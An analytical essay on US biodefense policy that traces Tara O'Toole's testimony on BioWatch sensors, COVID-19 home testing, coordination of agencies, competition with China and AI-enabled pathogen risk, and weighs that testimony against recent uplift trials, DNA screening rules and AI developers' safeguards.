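Detection systems need people to interpret their data. Health officials had complained that assessing BioWatch results took up scarce staff, while the government was cutting the money that paid for them. In 2006 O'Toole had proposed that students of medicine, nursing and public health have their tuition paid in return for government service. She also wanted to double the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the CDC's two-year training program for outbreak investigators, and send at least two thirds of its officers to state and local departments. About 70 people entered the program each year. Her plan would have raised the yearly number going to those departments from about 18 to more than 90, but Congress did not double the program.

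O'Toole also wanted Congress to create an under secretary at HHS, or preferably two or three, so that a senior official could coordinate the scattered preparedness programs. HHS had a larger budget than the Defense Department but no under secretaries, and 27 people reported directly to its secretary, Michael Leavitt. The law that created BARDA that December instead provided an assistant secretary for preparedness, one rank lower.

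### Detection research at Homeland Security

O'Toole took charge of research at DHS in 2009, two years after questioning the value of more sensors. Another office in the department ran BioWatch, but her directorate had developed the original technology and was still working on detection. In her Senate testimony, O'Toole (2011) was more favorable to sensors. She called the ability to detect an attack "crucial", named BioWatch as one way to detect one, and said her directorate would concentrate on near-real-time detection.

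Some of the change surely came with the job, since an under secretary cannot easily disparage her own department's program. But she was also describing different sensors. BioWatch is a "detect to treat" system, which at best lets officials start giving people medicine early. Her directorate was testing a "detect to protect" system in Boston's subway, where earlier experiments with harmless substitutes had shown how quickly an agent could spread. In this system, a cheap, fast sensor triggers a change in airflow and switches on a more reliable sensor. An evacuation or a call to health officials follows only if the second sensor also gives a positive result.

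This design partly addresses her objection about hesitant officials. Fast sensors often give false alarms, but a false alarm that only changes the ventilation causes little disruption, so nobody has to be certain before acting. However, the design works only in enclosed spaces.

Her directorate also developed a cheap air sampler to supplement BioWatch. It kept captured organisms alive so that laboratories could test them for antibiotic resistance. The directorate and the CDC produced a test that halved the time needed to find out which antibiotics would work against anthrax and plague. But the main gap she listed was that there was still no approved point-of-care test for a bioterror agent, four years after she had complained about the lack of one and two years after she had taken charge of research that could help supply it. Her staff were working with the Defense Department and the CDC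 on a test that might identify infections before symptoms appeared.

### What became of BioWatch

DHS had planned a third generation of BioWatch that would collect and analyse samples automatically and report within six hours. GAO reported a projected lifetime cost of $5.8 billion and found that the department had not properly established the need for it. DHS canceled it in April 2014, the year after O'Toole left. Its next replacement program, Biodefense for the 21st Century, combined quick trigger sensors with later confirmation, much as the Boston tests had. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department had paused the program to reassess what it needed. George told Congress that the program ended in 2024 after seven years. BioWatch still used its 2003 technology.

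In the 2026 spending law, Congress also dissolved the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which ran BioWatch, and distributed its staff and programs across the Department of Homeland Security under a coordinator (Coyle, 2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*). A former assistant secretary who led the office from 2023 to 2025 had defended it as small but vital in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Coyle expected the work to lose influence without an assistant secretary. George had thought beforehand that closing the office would make little difference, as long as the money and the mission survived.

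BioWatch has so far survived. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about 20 awards totalling $10 million, with applications closing in May. The president's 2027 budget would fund BioWatch through a separate office within the department's cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

DHS is meanwhile planning what one of its officials called "large investments" in detection (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). It already tests about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway and may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. In November it named eight finalists in a prize competition for algorithms that can find unfamiliar organisms in the mixed genetic material of an air or water sample. *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the department's view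 that traditional detection is not sufficient against computationally engineered agents. That is certainly true of a test for five known agents, but an unfamiliar sequence would give a health official even less information than a positive test for anthrax, which makes O'Toole's question about who would act on it harder to answer.

### Tests like pregnancy tests

On 20 November 2019, O'Toole told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed to be able to create tests as soon as somebody noticed an epidemic. People would use them "like pregnancy tests" to find out who was sick. She called this "strategically invaluable" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Biological Threats to United States National Security*, 2020). The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in China within weeks of her testimony.

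| Date | COVID-19 testing in the United States |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists in China release the virus's genome |
| 4 February 2020 | The FDA authorises the CDC's laboratory test |
| 29 February 2020 | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests while awaiting authorisation |
| 8 May 2020 | The FDA authorises the first rapid antigen test, for use by health workers |
| 17 November 2020 | The FDA authorises the first complete home test, by prescription |
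| 15 December 2020 | The FDA authorises the first home test without a prescription |
| January 2022 | The government begins mailing free home tests to households |

The CDC designed its laboratory test quickly, within about two weeks of seeing the genome, but most of the state laboratories that received the kits could not get one component to work, and the country lost most of February. A home test of the kind O'Toole had described took eleven months. The FDA authorised it four days after authorising the first COVID-19 vaccine, although a vaccine is much harder to develop and test.

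The delay was only partly technical. Antigen tests detect a viral protein on a paper strip, much as a pregnancy test detects a hormone. Manufacturers had used the method for decades, but they still had to find good antibodies for the new virus. The FDA also judged home tests as medical devices for diagnosing individuals, which favoured accuracy over speed and low cost. Supply was also a problem because Abbott, a leading manufacturer, cut production in the summer of 2021 when demand fell. Pharmacies ran out when the Omicron variant arrived in December. England had been offering everyone two free rapid tests a week since April.

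O'Toole was therefore right that such tests were within reach, but the country lacked the arrangements to approve, buy and make them quickly. Calling them "strategically invaluable" was too hopeful. Antigen tests miss many infections, especially in people without symptoms. Home tests helped people decide whether to stay home, but most users did not report their results to a health department, so official case counts became less reliable as home testing spread. This reduced officials' situational awareness, which O'Toole had also wanted to improve.

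### Who is in charge

In 2007 O'Toole said it was not clear who in government, or even which agency, "owns" situational awareness. DHS was planning a national system to combine health data from many sources, while the CDC was connecting hospitals directly to its own headquarters. She warned that DHS had assumed it would have data that nobody was collecting in usable form. She was largely right about the outcome, though the obstacle was legal as well as technical. George reported in 2025 that Congress had never required other agencies to give the resulting center their data. The center relied on public sources, and the Agriculture Department did not share reports from states and farmers with it.

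The first Trump administration published a National Biodefense Strategy in 2018, which George's commission had urged since 2015. O'Toole called it "detailed and coherent" in her 2019 written testimony but said that it underrated deliberate attacks, assigned no priorities, gave agencies no authority to match their responsibilities and provided no new resources. Thomas Inglesby, her colleague from Dark Winter, told the same hearing that the strategy did set national priorities. Its goals covered almost everything an agency might do about disease, so O'Toole had the stronger argument. GAO supported her on authority in February 2020, when it found no clear process for agencies to make joint decisions or shift resources between them.

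A third witness, the former CDC director Julie Gerberding, said it was unclear who in the White House would take charge of a grave pandemic. The administration had disbanded the National Security Council's directorate for biological threats in 2018 (Gerberding said 2017). The health secretary led the COVID-19 task force from late January 2020, the vice president replaced him in late February, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over much of the response in March.

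President Biden's October 2022 strategy addressed more of O'Toole's objections. It assigned tasks to named agencies, moved coordination to the White House and set deadlines, including 90 days to develop rapid tests for a new disease. COVID-19 home tests had taken almost four times as long. But the strategy still lacked funding, because Congress did not provide the $88 billion over five years that the administration had requested for pandemic preparedness.

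Congress created a permanent White House pandemic office in the same year, but the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed. Gerald Parker, who had responded to O'Toole on behalf of HHS in 2007, became the president's senior biosecurity adviser instead. George (2025) hoped in *The State of U.S. Biodefense*, delivered that May, that Parker would set up the coordinating council her commission had long wanted, but he resigned in July.

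By then HHS had announced it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000. In October 2025 members of the Epidemic Intelligence Service received layoff notices, which the government soon withdrew. Daniel Gerstein, O'Toole's former deputy at DHS, told Leader's Edge (2025) that the cuts would affect every part of preparing for and responding to biological events. George said the country was going back to a "human sentinel surveillance system," in which officials learn of a disease when people fall ill. O'Toole had also wanted to rely on patients and doctors, but she wanted doctors to have tests and health departments to be able to receive the results.

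George called biodefense "in crisis" and counted 15 cabinet departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian with some responsibility for it, none of which made it a top priority. She gave no figures for the effects of the cuts, and her commission exists to argue for biodefense. In *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise* (2026), Mauroni also disputes that she is an authority on the subject. Her description of divided responsibility is easier to accept than her claim of a crisis, because GAO and O'Toole described the same division under earlier administrations. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the White House pandemic office under Biden, reached a similar view. In *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (2026), he, Morrison and colleagues recommended modernising disease surveillance and reversing the decline of the institutions responsible for biodefense.

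## Engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence: the 2019 Senate testimony

BioWatch and the stockpile are mostly meant for known threats. At the November 2019 hearing where she called for home tests, O'Toole told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country also had to prepare for pathogens never seen in nature, because more and more people would be able to make them. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said the committee had not held one on biological threats in 20 years.

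### From code to weapon

O'Toole's argument begins with scientists' ability to read, write and edit DNA, the code that living things run on. Companies want to use this ability to make medicines, crops and materials, so the tools will spread around the world, along with people who know how to use them. The tools are dual-use, meaning they can do harm as well as good. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves them, O'Toole wrote, the creation of new pathogens "will be within reach of many more actors." Intelligence agencies will probably not learn beforehand what an attacker has made, so the country needs defences that work against an agent nobody has studied.

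She supported some of these claims much better than others. She said that the ability to read, write and edit DNA was improving faster than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Her testimony has no figures for this, but her later report for In-Q-Tel does. *The Biorevolution* (O'Toole, 2023) compares the first human genome, which took 13 years and over $3 billion to sequence, with machines that now do the job in less than a day for under $1,000. The cost fell about three-million-fold in 20 years, whereas Moore's Law would give a thousandfold improvement. The $3 billion also paid for much besides sequencing, so the true fall is smaller, but it is still much faster than Moore's Law would predict.

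That comparison covers only reading DNA. The same report describes writing DNA as slower and more expensive, and anyone who wants to make a new pathogen has to write or edit DNA.

The claim that the tools are spreading is well supported. Companies were already using engineered organisms to make insulin, flavours, fragrances and fabrics. Inglesby, O'Toole's colleague from Dark Winter, said that scientists had sequenced several thousand human genomes by 2013 and well over a million by 2019. He thought any government with some capability in the life sciences could sequence and synthesise whatever it wanted. But a technician who engineers yeast to make a fragrance does not necessarily know how to make a virus, so the number of people using the tools is only a rough indication of how many could misuse them.

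O'Toole offered the least support for the claim about AI. Her written testimony gives no study, figure or example of AI enabling someone to make a pathogen.

O'Toole cited the difficulty of gathering intelligence about weapons programs as an obstacle to warning. Past intelligence failures support her point. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned them, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. They made the opposite mistake in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that did not exist.

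Her conclusion about defence does not depend on the claim about AI, because vaccines on demand and rapid tests would help against any new disease, whatever its origin.

### What she told Ernst about AI

Ernst asked O'Toole how AI would affect both offensive and defensive uses of biotechnology. O'Toole replied that AI was already speeding up drug discovery and that Google had used machine vision to read genomes more accurately. She expected AI to improve DNA synthesis and editing as well. "It is mostly going to be beneficial," she said, citing new medicines and earlier knowledge of which drugs are toxic.

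She did not describe an offensive use. Better synthesis and editing would presumably help an attacker as well as a drug company, so her answer does not contradict her written testimony. But she missed her best chance to explain to the senators how AI would enable more people to make a weapon.

Ernst then asked how well placed the Defense Department was to use AI in biodefense. "I do not think they have thought about it yet," O'Toole said. Ernst said she would probably agree, and the other witnesses did not comment. Neither O'Toole nor Ernst gave evidence, though other testimony suggested that biodefense was not a priority at the Pentagon. Inglesby said the president had requested $300 million for the department's main biodefense program for 2020, compared with $560 million in 2014. O'Toole admired the biology office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military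 research, but the office had fewer than 50 people.

### Nature, states and the treaty

Gerberding, the former CDC director, twice compared nature to a terrorist, first when discussing African swine fever, which she said had killed or forced the culling of about half of China's pigs. At the end of the hearing, she called nature "the best terrorist of all." O'Toole replied, "That gets said a lot, and I think it is no longer true."

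The historical record supported Gerberding. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, while the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions worldwide. COVID-19 would soon kill more than a million Americans, although scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. But past deaths cannot settle O'Toole's argument, which was about what people could now do. Someone designing a pathogen can aim to cause harm, and evolution does not. However, she told the senators that the capacity to build such weapons "has been unleashed, and it is widely accessible." Her written testimony had described wide access as a future development, and nothing she presented showed that it already existed.

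The disagreement matters less for vaccines and tests than for spending on intelligence or on preventing misuse.

Inglesby agreed with O'Toole that states could make biological weapons. When Ernst asked about North Korea, Russia, China and Iran, he said that no technical barrier would stop any country with basic science and industry from doing so. He wanted the senators to value the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. It had created a taboo so strong that no country openly admitted to having a program. In her written statement, O'Toole instead stressed that there was no enforceable treaty.

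She is right that the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet program shows how much a member could hide. But if almost every country can make these weapons, as she told Ernst, most must be choosing not to. In recent years the State Department has accused only North Korea and Russia of having offensive programs. The taboo may explain this, or generals may find the weapons too hard to control. Either way, better tools alone would not lead more states to start programs. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, according to a review by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But a taboo among governments does little to restrain terrorists, and Inglesby wanted official risk assessments to include apocalyptic groups.

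### China as the worse threat

O'Toole spent most of her opening statement on the danger of losing the economic competition over biotechnology. She listed it third, after natural epidemics and deliberate attacks, but called it "in some ways worse than the first two."

O'Toole expected biology to become the main way of manufacturing things, and thought the country that led in it would gain economic power and "in all likelihood" military power. China had planned to raise biotechnology to 5 percent of its economy by 2020 and was building universities, laboratories and business parks to reach that goal. She did not think China's motives were only geopolitical, since it also had 100 million diabetics and an ageing population. She wanted the United States and China to cooperate where they could.

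The part of the testimony most closely tied to biodefense concerned medical supplies. O'Toole told the senators that the United States was "critically dependent" on China for many drugs, and that in a pandemic China would look after its own people first, as the United States would. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, she said, officials calculated that vaccinating every American would have taken four years' worth of needles. A few months after the hearing, shortages of masks and testing swabs confirmed her concerns about supply.

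Still, "worse" is hard to defend. A country that loses an industrial lead becomes poorer than it might have been and can try to recover, whereas a severe epidemic kills people within months. The ranking makes sense only if losing the industry would also leave the country unable to respond to epidemics and attacks. Her employer, In-Q-Tel, is a non-profit, but it invested in the kind of start-up she wanted the government to support, which is another reason to examine the ranking closely.

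O'Toole testified again on 7 March 2024, before a House committee on competition with China. *Growing Stakes*, her written testimony (O'Toole, 2024), concerns the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses biotechnology to make medicines, food, materials and other goods. It does not mention biological weapons. It describes AI as a research tool, which China was promoting through 17 clusters of universities and companies. She asked Congress for regional factories where companies could develop biological manufacturing, and for large genetic databases. She also proposed an international project to sequence food crops, since scientists had sequenced only about a tenth of the nearly 700 that people have historically grown.

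She cited an Australian think tank that compared countries by their most influential research papers. It put China well ahead in synthetic biology and biological manufacturing, but the United States ahead in developing medical countermeasures, the field that matters most for biodefense. Jason Kelly, who ran the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, told the committee that between 2018 and 2022 China's share of global production of biologics, drugs made using engineered cells, rose from 7 to 15 percent, while North America's fell from 35 to 30 percent.

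O'Toole thought the United States might need to bar some Chinese companies, but said that bans alone would not secure its lead. Congress has been more willing to pass bans, and in December 2025 it used the annual defence law to restrict federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, has made a case similar to O'Toole's. It warned of a global shift of power toward China and asked what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them.

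### "Not a credible near-term nightmare"

During questioning, Representative Ritchie Torres asked whether AI and biotechnology might one day let anyone, anywhere, make a "perfect pathogen" that was both highly lethal and highly contagious. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Growing Stakes* (2024), shows that O'Toole asked to take the question and replied, "I do not think that is a credible near-term nightmare." She said she was increasingly worried that "doomsday fears" would get in the way of productive uses of both technologies. She added that biosecurity was certainly necessary but should focus on what people could do today.

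This is a marked change of emphasis from 2019, though not quite a contradiction, because Torres had described something more extreme than "many more actors" and O'Toole's written forecast in 2019 had no date. It is much harder to reconcile with her statement to Gerberding that the capacity for powerful new weapons was already widely accessible. She had also continued to worry about weapons in between. The Sociable's *Biorevolution may advance human longevity, but also enable biological attacks* (2023) quoted a statement in her In-Q-Tel report that altered organisms could serve as "diverse, potentially covert, biological weapons."

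Her answer to Torres implies that promoting these tools conflicts to some extent with limiting their misuse. She expects the tools to spread because industry needs them, and she wants more industry. Her main reply is that the spread is "unavoidable." If so, a country that holds back loses influence over the technology without making anyone much safer. *The biorevolution is here*, an opinion article by Sewall and O'Toole, warned that neglecting bioengineering would leave other countries to "own, govern, and leverage" it.

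She has also suggested safeguards. In 2019 she recommended that the government fund research on ethics alongside research on synthetic biology, as it had with the Human Genome Project. She noted that 1970s fears about moving genes between organisms had not come true, partly because scientists had proceeded carefully. Her 2023 report called for open analysis of risks and benefits and warned that accidents could endanger the whole industry. At the 2024 hearing she said she wanted ordinary citizens to help work through specific cases.

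These are sensible proposals, but they are mostly about deliberation. Inglesby was more specific in 2019, when he objected to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, said that other countries were watching the United States fund them, and warned that instructions put online would stay there permanently. The conflict is also limited, because almost everything O'Toole proposed putting in her big, accessible databases for training AI, such as the genomes of crops and mammals, is of little use to someone making a human pathogen. A government could restrict data on the most dangerous viruses and open the rest.

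### What the newer evidence supports

O'Toole has made no known public statement about AI-enabled weapons since that exchange, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on her earlier claims, not on any view she may hold now.

People worry about two different risks from AI in biology. Harvard's Belfer Center considers help for inexperienced people the most immediate risk and AI-assisted design of pathogens the gravest in the long term. O'Toole's phrase "many more actors" is about inexperienced people gaining ability, and her warning about pathogens not seen in nature is about design.

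The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that AI could help design simpler things, such as individual molecules, but could not design a new virus, largely because nobody had suitable data to train it on. Someone would also still have to build and test any design in a laboratory. A member of the report's committee wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that people often overstate the risks compared with the limitations.

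Part of that conclusion was soon outdated. In September 2025, six months after the report, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked. These viruses are tiny and well understood, so a human virus would be far harder to design. The developers had also left viruses that infect people out of the training data. But O'Toole's prediction that AI would help people write genomes, not just read them, had come true within six years.

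The evidence on novices is more direct. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling steps in working with viruses. It randomly assigned them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances on a typical task.

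Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a much smaller trial with no laboratory work. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans.

| Trial | Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Active Site | Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
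| Anthropic | Average score for a written plan | 63% | 25% |

A study by Scale AI and SecureBio is consistent with Anthropic's. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices without it. AI evidently improved people's knowledge far more than their practical ability. This fits an old objection that making a weapon takes practical skill that nobody acquires by reading. OODA Loop's *Biological Smoke Detectors for the Digital Age* compared weapon-making to surgery, which anyone can read about online but few people can perform.

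The objection is good, but weaker than it used to be. Much of the skill lies in working out why an experiment has failed, and AI is good at that. In a 2025 troubleshooting test, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. Active Site's participants were also beginners using the models of mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory practice might gain more from AI than a beginner does, because he could act on the advice. Randall Larsen had worried about a similar attacker when he defended Dark Winter.

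In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Developers have reasons to make their models sound powerful and reasons to make them sound safe, so these judgements mainly show how uncertain the companies are.

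Opinion remains divided. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost every AI leader it asked privately named a killer pathogen as the biggest worry, but it described the scenario as plausible, not likely. O'Toole's 2019 claim now looks right about the direction of change but unproven about how many people could make a pathogen. AI has made information much easier to find and understand, but the trials do not show that it has enabled people without laboratory skills to make a working pathogen.

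### Screening DNA and restricting AI

In 2019, O'Toole mostly proposed ways to survive an attack. She wanted faster vaccines and tests, better data during epidemics, more officials who understood genomics and AI, and a national biotechnology strategy. She also criticised the 2018 biodefense strategy for lacking a way to track what new biotechnologies could do. She did not propose limits on who could order DNA or on the answers AI models give, which are now the two main ideas for preventing an attack.

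Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Many have done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan, released that July, again called for mandatory screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the plan's warning that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens.

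Rules tied to federal money do not bind private buyers, who can order from companies that do not screen. Screening software must also be updated as AI improves. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that some programs had missed many harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After the suppliers updated them, the programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Screening still suits O'Toole's argument well, because it applies to DNA synthesis, which an attacker with a good AI model would still need, and it hardly burdens the industry she wants to promote.

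Controls on AI depend more on the companies. Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests of their largest models. The Action Plan asked a federal center to evaluate leading models for biological risks, and a 2025 California law makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Otherwise, developers decide which biology questions their models will refuse. They cannot enforce those refusals on a model that anyone can download and alter. Several leading companies have signed an open letter asking Congress for stronger safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*.

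O'Toole's remedies have more support among biodefense specialists than they had in 2019. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) urged the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostic tests and medical countermeasures, which is close to the list she gave the Senate. But the government has cancelled BARDA's mRNA projects, and funding cuts have been proposed for 2027. Screening and AI safeguards cost the government far less than vaccines do, but they cannot help against natural epidemics or once someone has released a pathogen.
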